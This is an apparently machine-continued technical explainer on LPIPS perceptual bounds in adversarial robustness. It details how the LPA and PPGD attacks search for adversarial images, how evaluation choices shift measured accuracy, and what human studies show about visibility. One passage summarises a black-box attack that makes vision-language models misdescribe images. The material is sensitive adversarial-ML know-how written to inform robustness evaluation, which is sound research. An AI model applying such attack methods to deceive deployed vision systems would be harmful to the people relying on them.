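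The third column of the table compares each distance with a standard bound of 0.3. The last column compares it with 0.09, which an unsquared bound of 0.3 would equal on the standard scale if all the weights were 1.

| Change to the image | Standard LPIPS | Share of a bound of 0.3 | Share of a bound of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression | 0.006 | 2% | 7% |
| The vision-language study's attack | 0.067 | 22% | 74% |
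| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 25% | 82% |
| RAID, L∞ bound of 8/255 | 0.09 | 30% | 100% |
| RAID, L∞ bound of 16/255 | 0.24 | 80% | 267% |
| RAID, L∞ bound of 32/255 | 0.40 | 133% | 444% |

On the standard scale, a bound of 0.3 falls between RAID's results for 16 and 32 steps. Linear interpolation puts it at about 22 steps, more than five times the change in the robin attack. The bound also allows four times the distance of the two-pixel crop. If 0.3 is instead an unsquared bound and the weights are ignored, it matches RAID's mean for 8 steps, and the two-pixel crop uses most of the allowed distance.

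Both readings are rough. The rows are comparable only if the same backbone produced all six distances. Individual images vary around the mean, so an L∞ bound of 22 steps would put some images inside a standard bound of 0.3 and others outside it. The last column also doesn't account for the learned weights of the published version.

In a human study on ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues grouped LPIPS bounds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 with L∞ bounds of 2, 4 and 8 steps, respectively, because people found the attacks in each group about equally noticeable. Interpolating between the groups suggests that an unsquared bound of 0.3 corresponds to about 2.4 steps. This figure is based on how often people noticed the attacks, while the 8 steps from RAID are based on distance, so the two need not agree.

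On CIFAR-10, an unsquared bound of 0.3 is tight even by the standards of ordinary attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues measured an average AlexNet distance of 1.13 there across L∞, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks, which is nearly four times the bound. Squaring both figures gives about 1.28 and 0.09, a ratio of about 14. The L∞ attacks used a bound of 8 steps, the same as RAID's smallest, but the average distance across all four kinds of attack is far above the 0.3 that the square root of RAID's result would suggest. The smaller images, the missing weights and the other three kinds of attack could all contribute to the gap.

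The average suggests that many of those examples lie outside the 0.3 bound, but it does not show how many fall within it. A CIFAR-10 classifier could therefore withstand every image within an unsquared perceptual distance of 0.3 and still have no guarantee against a typical attack from that collection.

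## How does LPA find an adversarial example inside the bound?

There are too many images within an LPIPS distance of 0.3 from a photograph to check them all, so the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) searches for one that fools the classifier. It starts close to the original and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to push the classifier towards a mistake, with a penalty for leaving the bound. If the image ends up outside the bound, a final step moves it back in. In the worked examples below, a bound of 0.3 refers to unsquared LPIPS.

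### The loss and the penalty

A classifier gives every class a raw score, or logit, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Write $z_i(\tilde{x})$ for the score of class $i$ on the altered image and $y$ for the true class. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how wrong the classifier is with a margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) = \min\Big(\kappa,\ \max_{i \ne y} z_i(\tilde{x}) - z_y(\tilde{x})\Big)$$

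The loss is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the right one. If "robin" is correct and scores 9, and "truck" comes next with 6, the loss is −3. If the attacker changes the image so that "robin" scores 5 and "truck" scores 7, the difference is 2 and the classifier labels the image "truck". Any positive loss means a mistake. The constant κ, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1, caps the loss, so the attack gains nothing by increasing the difference beyond κ.

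The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

Under an L∞ bound the constraint is easy to enforce, because the attacker can clip each colour value separately. An LPIPS bound has no such shortcut, since its shape in pixel terms depends on a neural network. LPA therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty:

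$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ d(x, \tilde{x}) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows outside it in proportion to the excess distance, at a rate set by the weight λ. With a bound of 0.3, an image at distance 0.5 is 0.2 too far away, so the penalty is 0.002 when λ is 0.01 and 20 when λ is 100. Changing the classifier's label from robin to truck raises the loss from −3 to the cap of 1, a gain of 4, so the small weight barely restrains the attack, while the large one outweighs any gain from going outside the bound.

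Rony, Granger and colleagues (2021) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that penalty methods dominate attack research but are slow in practice. These methods are appealing because they work with almost any distance, and the paper lists SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS among the distances researchers have used with them.

### One run at a bound of 0.3

Laidlaw and colleagues use 40 steps per round when they test a classifier. At a bound of 0.3, a run goes as follows.

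1. Add random noise to the original, with a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 2.6 steps out of 255), and set λ to 0.01.
2. Calculate the gradient of the penalised loss, which is the direction in pixel space that raises it fastest, and scale the gradient to length one.
3. Make a trial move of length 0.1 in that direction and measure the LPIPS distance it covers. If the answer is 0.02, then each unit of pixel movement is worth about 0.2 in LPIPS, and a step of 0.3 in LPIPS needs a pixel movement of 1.5.
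4. Take the step, then repeat from the gradient calculation with a smaller step. The step size at step $t$ of $T$ is $\varepsilon \cdot 0.1^{t/T}$, so it falls from about 0.3 to 0.095 halfway through and 0.03 at the end.
5. After 40 steps, measure the distance from the original. If it is more than 0.3, multiply λ by ten.
6. Start another round from the current image, with the step size back near 0.3. After five rounds, project the image into the bound if it is still outside.

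Step 3 uses the trial move to estimate a slope from two nearby points, a method called a finite difference. The estimate relies on LPIPS growing in proportion to the length of the move, which is only roughly true when the move is large.

The five rounds can use λ values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Because the attack discards the gradient's length, λ affects only the direction of a step. The steps in one round add up to about 4.6 in LPIPS, or about 15 times the bound. The attack can therefore move an image well outside the bound until the classifier gets it wrong, then bring it back inside.

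The published pseudocode doesn't cover the case where an image is inside the bound and its loss has reached the cap. The gradient is then zero and can't be scaled to length one, so working software needs a rule for this case. The pseudocode also returns the last image rather than the best one found, so an attack could find a valid adversarial example in the third round and lose it in the fourth.

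### PPGD's more careful step

LPA uses LPIPS to determine how far to move, but takes the direction from an ordinary pixel gradient. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) uses LPIPS for both.

At each step, PPGD treats the loss and the network's activations as if they changed in straight lines. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss and $\delta$ for the step, with $J$ the Jacobian as before. The problem becomes

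$$\max_\delta\ g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert J\delta \rVert_2 \le \eta$$

where η is the step size in LPIPS. At the best step, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the constraint must point the same way, which means that $J^\top J \delta$ is a multiple of $g$. Solving for δ and scaling it to the right length gives

$$\delta^* = \eta\, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\lVert J (J^\top J)^{-1} g \rVert_2}$$

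In the earlier example, the two grey pixels have response strengths of 10 and 0.1. If raising either pixel increases the loss with a slope of 1, a PPGD step of 0.03 in LPIPS changes the second pixel by 0.3 and barely changes the first, so the loss rises by 0.3. LPA moves both pixels by the same amount, so it can move them only 0.003 before the sensitive first pixel brings the LPIPS distance to 0.03. The loss then rises by 0.006, a fiftieth as much.

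For a real photograph, $J^\top J$ has about 23 billion entries, so the matrix is far too large to invert. PPGD instead approximates the solution with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the product of the matrix with a few vectors. These products can be computed through the network without storing the matrix. If a step takes the image outside the bound, PPGD projects it back inside.

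PPGD looks much stronger than LPA on the toy example, but LPA is usually the stronger attack in tests that measure distance with AlexNet. The five iterations PPGD uses to choose each step's direction may be too few for an image with 150,528 colour values. PPGD also returns to the bound after every step, so it can't search outside the bound as LPA does, and it takes 40 steps where LPA takes 200. Laidlaw and colleagues did not vary these differences one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Taking fewer steps does not save PPGD much computing. By their formulas, with ten halvings per projection and AlexNet as the separate network, PPGD needs 800 forward passes (runs of an image through a network) per image, and LPA needs 612.

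### Two ways back inside the bound

Projection takes an image that is too far from the original and returns one that is close enough. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two methods.

The bisection method shrinks the whole change by one factor, α. It tries half the change, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on for ten tries. The pseudocode returns the last α it tried, even if that leaves the image outside the bound. Suppose an image is at distance 0.5, the bound is 0.3, and distance shrinks in proportion to the change. The right α is 0.6, but the tenth try is 0.6006, so the projected image is at distance 0.3003, just outside the bound.

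Newton's method instead changes the pixels in the direction that reduces LPIPS fastest. It aims for 0.01 inside the bound and repeats until the measured distance is low enough, usually after two or three steps. Suppose an attacker has changed the two grey pixels by 0.05 and 1, for a distance of 0.51. Bisection cuts both changes by about 41%, to 0.029 and 0.59. One Newton step reduces the distance to 0.293 by cutting the first change to 0.028 and leaving the second at almost 1. Newton's method therefore keeps the large change that barely affects AlexNet, which is what an attacker wants.

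The paper's appendix contradicts itself about which method the team used. It describes Newton's method as the one used throughout the paper, and later describes bisection the same way. The commands published with the team's code, *perceptual-advex*, specify Newton's method for CIFAR-10 but rely on the software's default for ImageNet-100. The results suggest that the team used Newton's method for ImageNet-100 too. In the main ImageNet-100 table, a classifier trained with self-bounded PAT, the team's defence, has 29.2% accuracy under PPGD and 2.4% under LPA. In the appendix, a PAT-trained classifier scored 28.7% and 2.4% with Newton's method, but 45.2% and 4.2% with bisection.

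### Images that end up outside

Fast-LPA is the training variant that skips projection. It makes a single pass of usually ten steps, while λ rises from about 1 to 10. It needs 31 forward passes when AlexNet is the separate network, about a twentieth of LPA's computation. The last step still covers a tenth of the bound, so with a bound of 0.3, an image on the edge could finish at about 0.33, and one already outside could finish further away.

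Fast-LPA can return images outside the bound, which is acceptable in training but would be an error in an evaluation. An image at 0.33 that fools the classifier is not an adversarial example within 0.3, and counting it as one could make the classifier look less robust at that bound than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore rule out Fast-LPA for evaluation.

A projected image can also end up outside the bound because software often changes it after the attack. The pseudocode for LPA doesn't limit colour values to the range from 0 to 1, so whoever saves the image has to clip them. Saving in the usual 8-bit format then rounds each value to one of 256 levels. For a 224-pixel image, this rounding produces an L2 change of about 0.44, roughly a fourteenth of what the robin attack allows.

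Rounding can raise or lower the LPIPS distance, and it can also undo the classifier's mistake. JPEG compression or resizing would alter the image further.

An evaluator should therefore save the image, reload it, and check both its label and its distance from the original. The distance check has to use the same network as the attack. Two distances "from AlexNet" may come from different networks, because the commands in *perceptual-advex* specify a version called "alexnet_cifar" for CIFAR-10 and plain "alexnet" for ImageNet-100.

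### One classifier, very different scores

Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one PAT-trained ImageNet-100 classifier using both attacks, both projections, and distances computed with either AlexNet or the classifier itself. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Network that measures distance | Bound | Bisection | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | AlexNet | 0.5 | 45.2% | 28.7% |
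| LPA | AlexNet | 0.5 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| PPGD | The classifier | 0.25 | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| LPA | The classifier | 0.25 | 39.6% | 53.8% |

The four AlexNet results use the same classifier and the same bound. They differ only in the search, and accuracy ranges from 45.2% down to 2.4%. With Newton's method, at least 26.3% of the test images were classified correctly under PPGD but misclassified under LPA. Each of those images had an adversarial example within the 0.5 bound that PPGD missed.

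A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, provided that the image really is inside the bound, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. The true robust accuracy on a set of test images is the share for which no image within the bound fools the classifier. Accuracy measured under an attack can only overestimate it. For this classifier at an AlexNet distance of 0.5, the true robust accuracy is at most 2.4%, and a better attack might lower that limit to zero. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every image within the bound, can set a lower limit. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that passing their attacks may give a false sense of security.

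LPA is sometimes weaker than PPGD. When the classifier's own network was used to measure distance, Newton's method weakened both attacks, and LPA then did worse than PPGD. One possible reason is that the pixel changes that reduce the distance fastest also mislead the classifier, since the distance and the classification now depend on the same network. Instead of choosing one attack, an evaluator can run them all and count an image as robust only if none succeeds.

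The choice of attack can change which of two classifiers ranks higher. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with self-bounded PAT at a bound of 0.5 did better than one trained at 0.4 under PPGD (13.1% against 10.9%) but worse under LPA (2.1% against 3.2%), though both gaps are small.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In their 2020 preprint, Laidlaw and colleagues picked a wrong class at random for each ImageNet-100 image and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose that class. A PAT-trained classifier kept 55.7% accuracy under PPGD at a bound of 1, and 2.0% under LPA. The PPGD figure is nearly double the 28.7% in the table at a bound of 0.5. The preprint also used bisection and may have tested a differently trained classifier, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap between the two PPGD results.

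The closest evidence for a bound of 0.3 comes from ImageNet-100 classifiers trained to resist the attack used against them. LPA succeeded on 76.5% of images at an AlexNet bound of 0.25 and 98.4% at 0.5, while PPGD succeeded on 47.9% and 68.6%. Linear interpolation gives estimates of about 81% for LPA and 52% for PPGD at an unsquared bound of 0.3. The true share of vulnerable images could be higher than either estimate.

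### Spending the budget without a hard limit

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) instead combines ten existing attacks, most of them designed for pixel bounds. At each stage, it runs all ten on the current image, then takes a weighted average of the ten results and the unchanged image. This average becomes the input to the next stage. The attacker learns only the weights, eleven per stage or 33 for three stages, and can then reuse them on new images.

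The weights minimise a loss with two parts:

$$1.3 \cdot f_y(\tilde{x}) + 1.0 \cdot \big(1 - \text{SSIM}(x, \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $f_y(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's confidence in the true class, from 0 to 1. Lowering that confidence by 0.1 counts as much as 0.13 of SSIM, so the formula trades success against visual similarity and sets no maximum distance. An image can be clipped to an LPIPS limit, although Nafi and colleagues write that strict clipping is impossible for both SSIM and LPIPS. As a change that exceeds the limit is scaled down to nothing, its LPIPS distance falls continuously to zero, so at some scale it equals the limit. The bisection method relies on this, though the resulting image may no longer fool the classifier.

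The table shows results on 1,000 test images for a CIFAR-100 classifier trained to withstand attacks. The second column gives the average success rate across five conditions, which are the classifier alone and the classifier with each of four defences that clean up the image first, such as JPEG compression. SSIM has a maximum of 100 in this table. CW is an older attack by Carlini and Wagner and one of DASH's ten components. AdvAD and DiffAttack use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

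| Attack | Success, classifier alone | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 94.4 | 0.0139 |
| CW | 100% | 84.1% | 94.4 | 0.0153 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.2 | 0.0288 |
| DiffAttack | 77.5% | 77.2% | 91.2 | 0.0169 |

DASH has no advantage over CW in success rate and almost none in SSIM against the classifier alone, but it does better when a defence processes the image. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to CW's loss, which stops falling once the classifier makes a mistake, whereas DASH keeps lowering the confidence in the true class. LPA's loss has a similar cap, so its adversarial examples may also be fragile under compression. On ImageNet, DASH averaged 97.0% success with an SSIM of 96.5.

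Nafi and colleagues also suggest that several stages help DASH escape dead ends in the search. Its average success rate rose from 51.9% with one stage to 99.5% with two, but the mean LPIPS distance also rose more than fourfold, from 0.0027 to 0.0115. The second stage gave the attack both another attempt and a larger change to the image, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed to the higher success rate.

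DASH's mean distance of 0.0139 is less than 5% of a standard LPIPS bound of 0.3. If 0.0139 is a standard LPIPS distance and every weight were 1, the unsquared equivalent would be about 0.12, also well below 0.3. Both comparisons rely on an average, and DASH put no hard limit on the distance of any single image. To turn its success rate into a robust accuracy at 0.3, an evaluator would have to measure every successful adversarial image and count only those within the bound.

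## Can people see the changes that the bound allows?

People can sometimes see the changes. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people ImageNet-100 photographs before and after an LPA attack. Viewers called 14% of the pairs different at an unsquared AlexNet bound of 0.25, and 27% at 0.5. Linear interpolation gives about 17% at 0.3, a bound the study did not test. This estimate is an average over many photographs, each of which people saw for one second. For standard LPIPS, a small study from 2026 suggests that people can usually see changes at distances of around 0.3.

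### What the participants saw

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw a photograph and an altered copy of it, in random order, for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then had to answer "same" or "different". The blank screen makes the task harder because, without it, the changed pixels would flicker and draw the eye. The timing is the same as in the second experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

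Laidlaw and colleagues call the share of "different" answers an attack's perceptibility. Some pairs were two copies of the same image, and participants called 4.1% of these "different", so an attack that nobody could see should have a perceptibility of about 4%.

They tested seven attacks at three bounds each: LPA, PPGD, the two pixel-bounded attacks, one that alters the frequency values stored in a JPEG file, one that shifts parts of the picture slightly (StAdv) and one that changes its colours (ReColorAdv). They ran each attack against a classifier trained to resist it. The table lists results from the smallest bound to the largest, with L∞ in steps out of 255 and L2 on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

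| Attack | Bounds | Pairs called "different" | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2, 4, 8 | 7%, 11%, 39% | 30.4%, 44.3%, 55.7% |
| L2 | 2.4, 4.7, 9.4 | 8%, 12%, 51% | 40.6%, 59.0%, 88.5% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% | 19.5%, 25.2%, 44.0% |
| StAdv | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% | 28.1%, 34.7%, 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% | 14.8%, 30.8%, 71.1% |
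| PPGD | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% | 47.9%, 68.6%, 91.8% |
| LPA | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% | 76.5%, 98.4%, 100.0% |

The paper reports about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. If these were spread evenly over the 21 combinations of attack and bound, each combination would have about 670 answers on 133 pairs. But the paper also mentions about 1,000 answers per combination, which would total 21,000, so the exact sample size behind each percentage is unclear.

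Five people judged each pair, and some changes are easier to see than others, so the 670 answers behind LPA's 14% aren't independent. The 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 points if they were independent, and about 6 points if all five people always agreed.

### An estimate for 0.3

A bound of 0.3 is a fifth of the way from 0.25 to 0.5, so the interpolation for LPA is

$$14\% + \tfrac{1}{5}\,(27\% - 14\%) = 16.6\%$$

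Interpolating between the squared distances gives 15.9% instead. The choice of scale therefore matters less than the sampling error. For PPGD, the same method gives about 7%.

Some of those "different" answers are false alarms. If viewers would answer "different" 4.1% of the time whatever was on the screen, then they actually noticed a difference in about 13% of the LPA pairs at 0.3.

Laidlaw and colleagues write that LPA reduces their most robust ImageNet-100 classifier to 2.4% accuracy "while remaining imperceptible". At the bound used for that result, 0.5, viewers saw a difference in 27% of LPA pairs, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. Even at 0.25, they saw a difference in LPA pairs more than three times as often as in identical ones. It would be more accurate to say that the changes are often hard to notice at a glance.

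Visibility also varies a lot among attacks with the same "small", "medium" or "large" label. At the medium bounds, it ranges from 9% for PPGD to 42% for ReColorAdv. The earlier estimate of 2.4 L∞ steps for an unsquared bound of 0.3 relied on those labels. If we match the visibility percentages directly, PPGD's changes at this bound are about as noticeable as L∞ changes of 2.2 steps, while LPA's are about as noticeable as L∞ changes of 4.8 steps.

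### Why was PPGD harder to see?

At a bound of 0.5, people said the images differed in three times as many LPA pairs as PPGD pairs. Subtracting the 4.1% false-alarm rate from both rates raises the ratio to nearly five. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large, even with the wider margins.

One possible explanation is that PPGD's final images fell short of the bound, since nothing in the method forces them to its edge. At a bound of 1, viewers called 25% of PPGD's pairs different, close to the 27% for LPA at a bound of 0.5. If visibility depended only on LPIPS distance, and LPA's images reached the edge of their bound, PPGD's images would have been at a distance of roughly 0.5, half of what their bound allowed.

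The other possibility is that both attacks reached similar distances but made different kinds of changes, and that LPIPS underestimates how visible LPA's changes are. This would weaken the bound more, because an attacker could then make changes more or less visible without altering the measured distance. Laidlaw and colleagues plot the average distances but don't report how much of its budget PPGD used. Measuring the distance of every PPGD and LPA image in their published data would help to decide between the two explanations.

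In the same results, LPA's lead over PPGD shrinks when the two are compared at equal visibility, although Laidlaw and colleagues call LPA "by far the strongest" attack at a given level of perceptibility. Interpolating PPGD's results to 14% visibility gives a success rate of about 76%, almost the same as LPA's 76.5%. At 25% visibility, PPGD succeeded on 91.8% of images, and interpolation gives about 95% for LPA. LPA reaches a higher success rate within a given bound, but much of that advantage comes with more visible changes. Both attacks still do much better than the L2 attack, which would succeed on about 60% of images at 14% visibility, although it was tested on a classifier with different training.

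### An average can hide individual photographs

The main evidence for LPIPS in this study is the correlation of 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found between the average AlexNet distance of each attack's images and the share of "different" answers for that attack. It shows that attacks with larger average distances tend to be more visible, but not how well LPIPS predicts whether someone will notice the change to a particular photograph.

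Average distance can correlate perfectly with the share of changes that people notice, even when distance is a poor predictor of whether they will notice the change to a single image. Suppose an attack produces distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at three bounds, and people notice 10%, 20% and 30% of the changes. The correlation is 1. The averages would be the same if half the photographs showed clear skies and half showed gravel, and people noticed 20%, 40% and 60% of the changes to the skies but none of the changes to the gravel. People would then notice some of the changes to the skies at a distance of 0.2, but no changes to the gravel even at 0.6.

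The 17% estimate has the same ambiguity. It could mean that a viewer has a one-in-six chance of noticing the change in each photograph, or that everyone notices it in one photograph in six and no one notices it in the rest. The second case is much better for an attacker who can choose the photograph, because careful selection could then avoid detection altogether.

The correlation also covers a wide range of attacks, from ones that people called different 6% of the time to one that they called different 75% of the time. A distance can separate faint changes from obvious ones but rank the faint ones poorly, and a bound of 0.3 is at the faint end. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared several networks on the same pairs and kept the one with the highest correlation, which tends to overstate that network's correlation slightly. AlexNet was still a reasonable choice, because Zhang and colleagues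 had also found that it agreed best with people, and a normally trained ResNet-50 did nearly as well in Laidlaw and colleagues' study.

Even distances from a network with random, untrained weights correlated with the participants' answers better than pixel distance (L2) did. Like the tests by Zhang and colleagues, this result supports using LPIPS rather than L2 but doesn't establish a visibility threshold.

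The team released the image pairs and the answers, so other researchers can compare distance and visibility one image at a time. But each pair has only five answers, which is too few to reliably classify the change in a single pair as visible or invisible. If viewers notice a particular change 17% of the time, there is a 39% chance that all five will answer "same". Pooling pairs with similar distances and then comparing smooth photographs with textured ones would be more informative.

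### What a careful observer might notice

One second is enough for only a few glances at a photograph. Someone who could flip between the two images, zoom in or study one area closely would probably notice more. Mechanical Turk workers also view the images from different distances, on their own screens, which vary in size and brightness.

People's answers depend on their caution as well as their eyesight. In the standard model from vision research, a viewer gets a noisy impression of how much two images differ and says "different" when it passes a personal cut-off. These participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which suggests that they set a high cut-off. They called 14% of LPA pairs different at a bound of 0.25. If the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread for identical and altered pairs, these rates imply that the average impressions for the two kinds of pair are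 0.66 standard deviations apart. Viewers with the same eyesight but a lower cut-off, who called 20% of identical pairs different, would call about 43% of those LPA pairs different.

The 43% depends on the model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure it, but it shows why "14% noticed" doesn't mean that the other 86% of changes were invisible. A forced choice avoids much of this problem. The researcher shows the original and two copies, one of them altered, and asks which copy has changed. Viewers can't answer "same", so cautious and bold viewers should get similar scores, and a score reliably above 50% means that people can see at least some of the changes.

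Even viewers who can only guess which of two photographs has changed, and so score 50%, might choose the altered one slightly more often than chance when asked which looks more like a cat. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test for such effects, so the "same" answers in their study show only that people did not report a difference.

The test was in one respect harder on the attacker than ordinary viewing is, because participants saw the original within a second or so of the altered copy. A person who comes across an image online usually doesn't have the original to compare it with. Two studies from 2026 tested that situation by showing altered images on their own.

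### Judging images without the original

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) present M-Attack-V2, which alters a picture so that a vision-language model describes something else. They limited the changes with L∞ bounds rather than a perceptual bound. Participants saw 50 images in random order, 25 altered and 25 untouched, and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of users.

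With a bound of 16 steps out of 255, participants identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. With a bound of 8 steps, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. The difference between the two rates fell by about half, from 40 percentage points to about 20, which is a larger relative fall than in the detection rate alone. The attack still worked on some models at the lower bound. Its success rate fell from 100% to 98% on Grok 4.7 and from 94% to 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

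These participants knew that some images had been altered and were looking for signs of it, which makes the low detection rates more impressive. But each test had only 25 altered images, so a single image changes the detection rate by four percentage points. Zhao and colleagues list the small human study among their work's limitations.

In the second test, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16 steps. They were told that exactly half the images were altered, although all of them were, and were asked to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2.

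Those percentages must average 50%, however visible the changes are, because each participant had to choose half the images. The test therefore ranks the attacks but doesn't measure how often people would notice any of them. Still, participants chose AnyAttack's images far more often than SSA-CWA's, even though all four attacks had the same L∞ bound and SSA-CWA had a slightly larger average L2 distance.

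The other 2026 study measured LPIPS as well as detection. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, LTA, that edits an image's compressed code and decodes it into pixels, using part of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers showed eight participants one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. The study used 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks.

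The table shows the answers beside the mean LPIPS distances from a larger set of 1,000 images. Attackers often design an image against a stand-in classifier and hope it fools other classifiers too. Each LPIPS range covers three such stand-ins, because Shaar and colleagues don't say which one they used for the images in the human study.

| Images | Mean LPIPS | Judged "modified" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 8.5% |
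| DiffAttack | 0.12–0.15 | 43.0% |
| LTA | 0.23–0.32 | 81.0% |
| GI-FGSM | 0.32–0.34 | 80.8% |
| P2FA | 0.23–0.26 | 88.5% |

The paper doesn't name the version of LPIPS either, but it is probably the standard one that most papers report. If so, its results come much closer to testing a standard bound of 0.3 than anything in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues. P2FA's average distance was below 0.3 with all three stand-ins, yet participants judged 88.5% of its images to be modified. DiffAttack's average distance was less than half the bound, and without seeing the originals, participants identified 43% of its images as modified.

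Participants called clean images "original" 91.5% of the time, so an attack that nobody could detect should also score about 91.5%, not the 50% that Shaar and colleagues describe as chance level. DiffAttack was harder to detect than the other three attacks, but its score of 57% is well below 91.5%, so its changes are far from invisible.

LPIPS correctly ranks DiffAttack as the least visible attack, since it had both the lowest distance and the lowest detection rate. But LPIPS misranks P2FA and GI-FGSM. P2FA had the lower distance with every stand-in, yet participants detected it about eight points more often. With eight participants, that difference could partly reflect the habits of one or two people, and Shaar and colleagues call their study a directional signal, not a definitive test.

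LTA's 81% may also partly reflect damage from encoding and decoding the photographs, rather than from the attack. Encoding and decoding alone gave a mean LPIPS of 0.118, and some participants may have noticed the softened detail. The study had no control group of images that were encoded and decoded without an attack, so we can't tell how much this step contributed.

People identified 42% of M-Attack-V2's images and 81% of LTA's at the same nominal bound of 16 steps. But LTA penalises larger changes rather than forbidding them, so some pixels may change by more than 16 steps. The LTA study also used a larger share of altered images (four-fifths, compared with half), and participants who see many altered images may learn what to look for.

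### A lower distance without a claim about people

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports LPIPS distances but does not call any of the changes invisible. An L1 bound limits the total change an attack can make, but the attack can concentrate that change in a few colour values. The study added a second limit, on the change to any single value, and reran existing attacks under both limits.

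For one attack on an ImageNet classifier, limiting the change in each pixel value to 4 steps out of 255 reduced the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%, while the median LPIPS distance fell by 68%. For another attack, a limit of 8 steps barely reduced the success rate, from 89.7% to 88.8%, and lowered the median LPIPS distance by 38%. DISTS, a different learned distance that compares texture and structure, fell by 62% for the first attack and 33% for the second.

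A tighter limit could lower the median by making the most conspicuous attacks fail and drop out of the sample. The study therefore also compared only the images on which the attack succeeded under both conditions, and the distances still fell. The paper presents this as evidence of lower measured distortion and explicitly does not claim that people can't see the changes. No human viewers took part, and both distances come from neural networks, so they could both miss the same visible changes. The P2FA result supports this caution, since people detected P2FA's images more often than GI-FGSM's even though P2FA's had a lower LPIPS distance.

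## Can the distance be wrong about which images look alike?

LPIPS can be wrong in both directions. It can assign a large distance to two images that look alike, so a bound of 0.3 excludes a change nobody would notice. This can make a classifier look safer than it is, because the test doesn't include that change. LPIPS can also assign a small distance to two images that look different. The bound then allows a change anyone would notice, and the classifier can look less safe than it is because the test counts a plainly altered image as an imperceptible attack.

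### Large distances between images that look alike

To test for overestimates, Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used BAPPS, the human judgements that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. For each item, people chose which of two damaged copies of an image patch was closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 items on which every voter chose the same copy. Where a metric also ranked that copy as closer, they searched for a faint change to it that would make the metric rank the other copy as closer. If the change is too faint to see, people's choice should stay the same.

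The table shows the share of correct rankings that each of three attacks reversed. The fast gradient sign method changes each colour value by up to about 6 out of 255 in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes up to 30 small steps and changes no colour value by more than about 4. The third attack changes a single pixel and requires only the metric's output. In the table, DISTS is the learned distance that compares texture and structure.

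| Metric | Correct before attack | Reversed by one step | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 pixel distance | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |

LPIPS with AlexNet was the most accurate metric here before the attacks, but under PGD it kept its correct ranking on only about 20% of all the items. Plain L2 distance did so on 61%. The single-pixel result depends partly on size, because one pixel is a bigger share of these 64-pixel patches than of a 224-pixel photograph. Small image size doesn't explain the PGD result, because on another dataset, with images 768 pixels on a side, PGD reversed 99.7% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet.

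Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see. They also measured the average size of the changes and found it small. For PGD against LPIPS with AlexNet, the root-mean-square change was 1.3 steps out of 255. They did not ask new viewers to compare the attacked copies.

A reversed ranking doesn't directly show how far the distance moved. But where LPIPS with AlexNet had ranked the copies correctly, their distances from the original differed by 0.169 on average, so reversing the ranking for an average item takes a shift of more than half a standard LPIPS bound of 0.3. The items that flipped may have had smaller gaps than average, so typical shifts could be smaller too.

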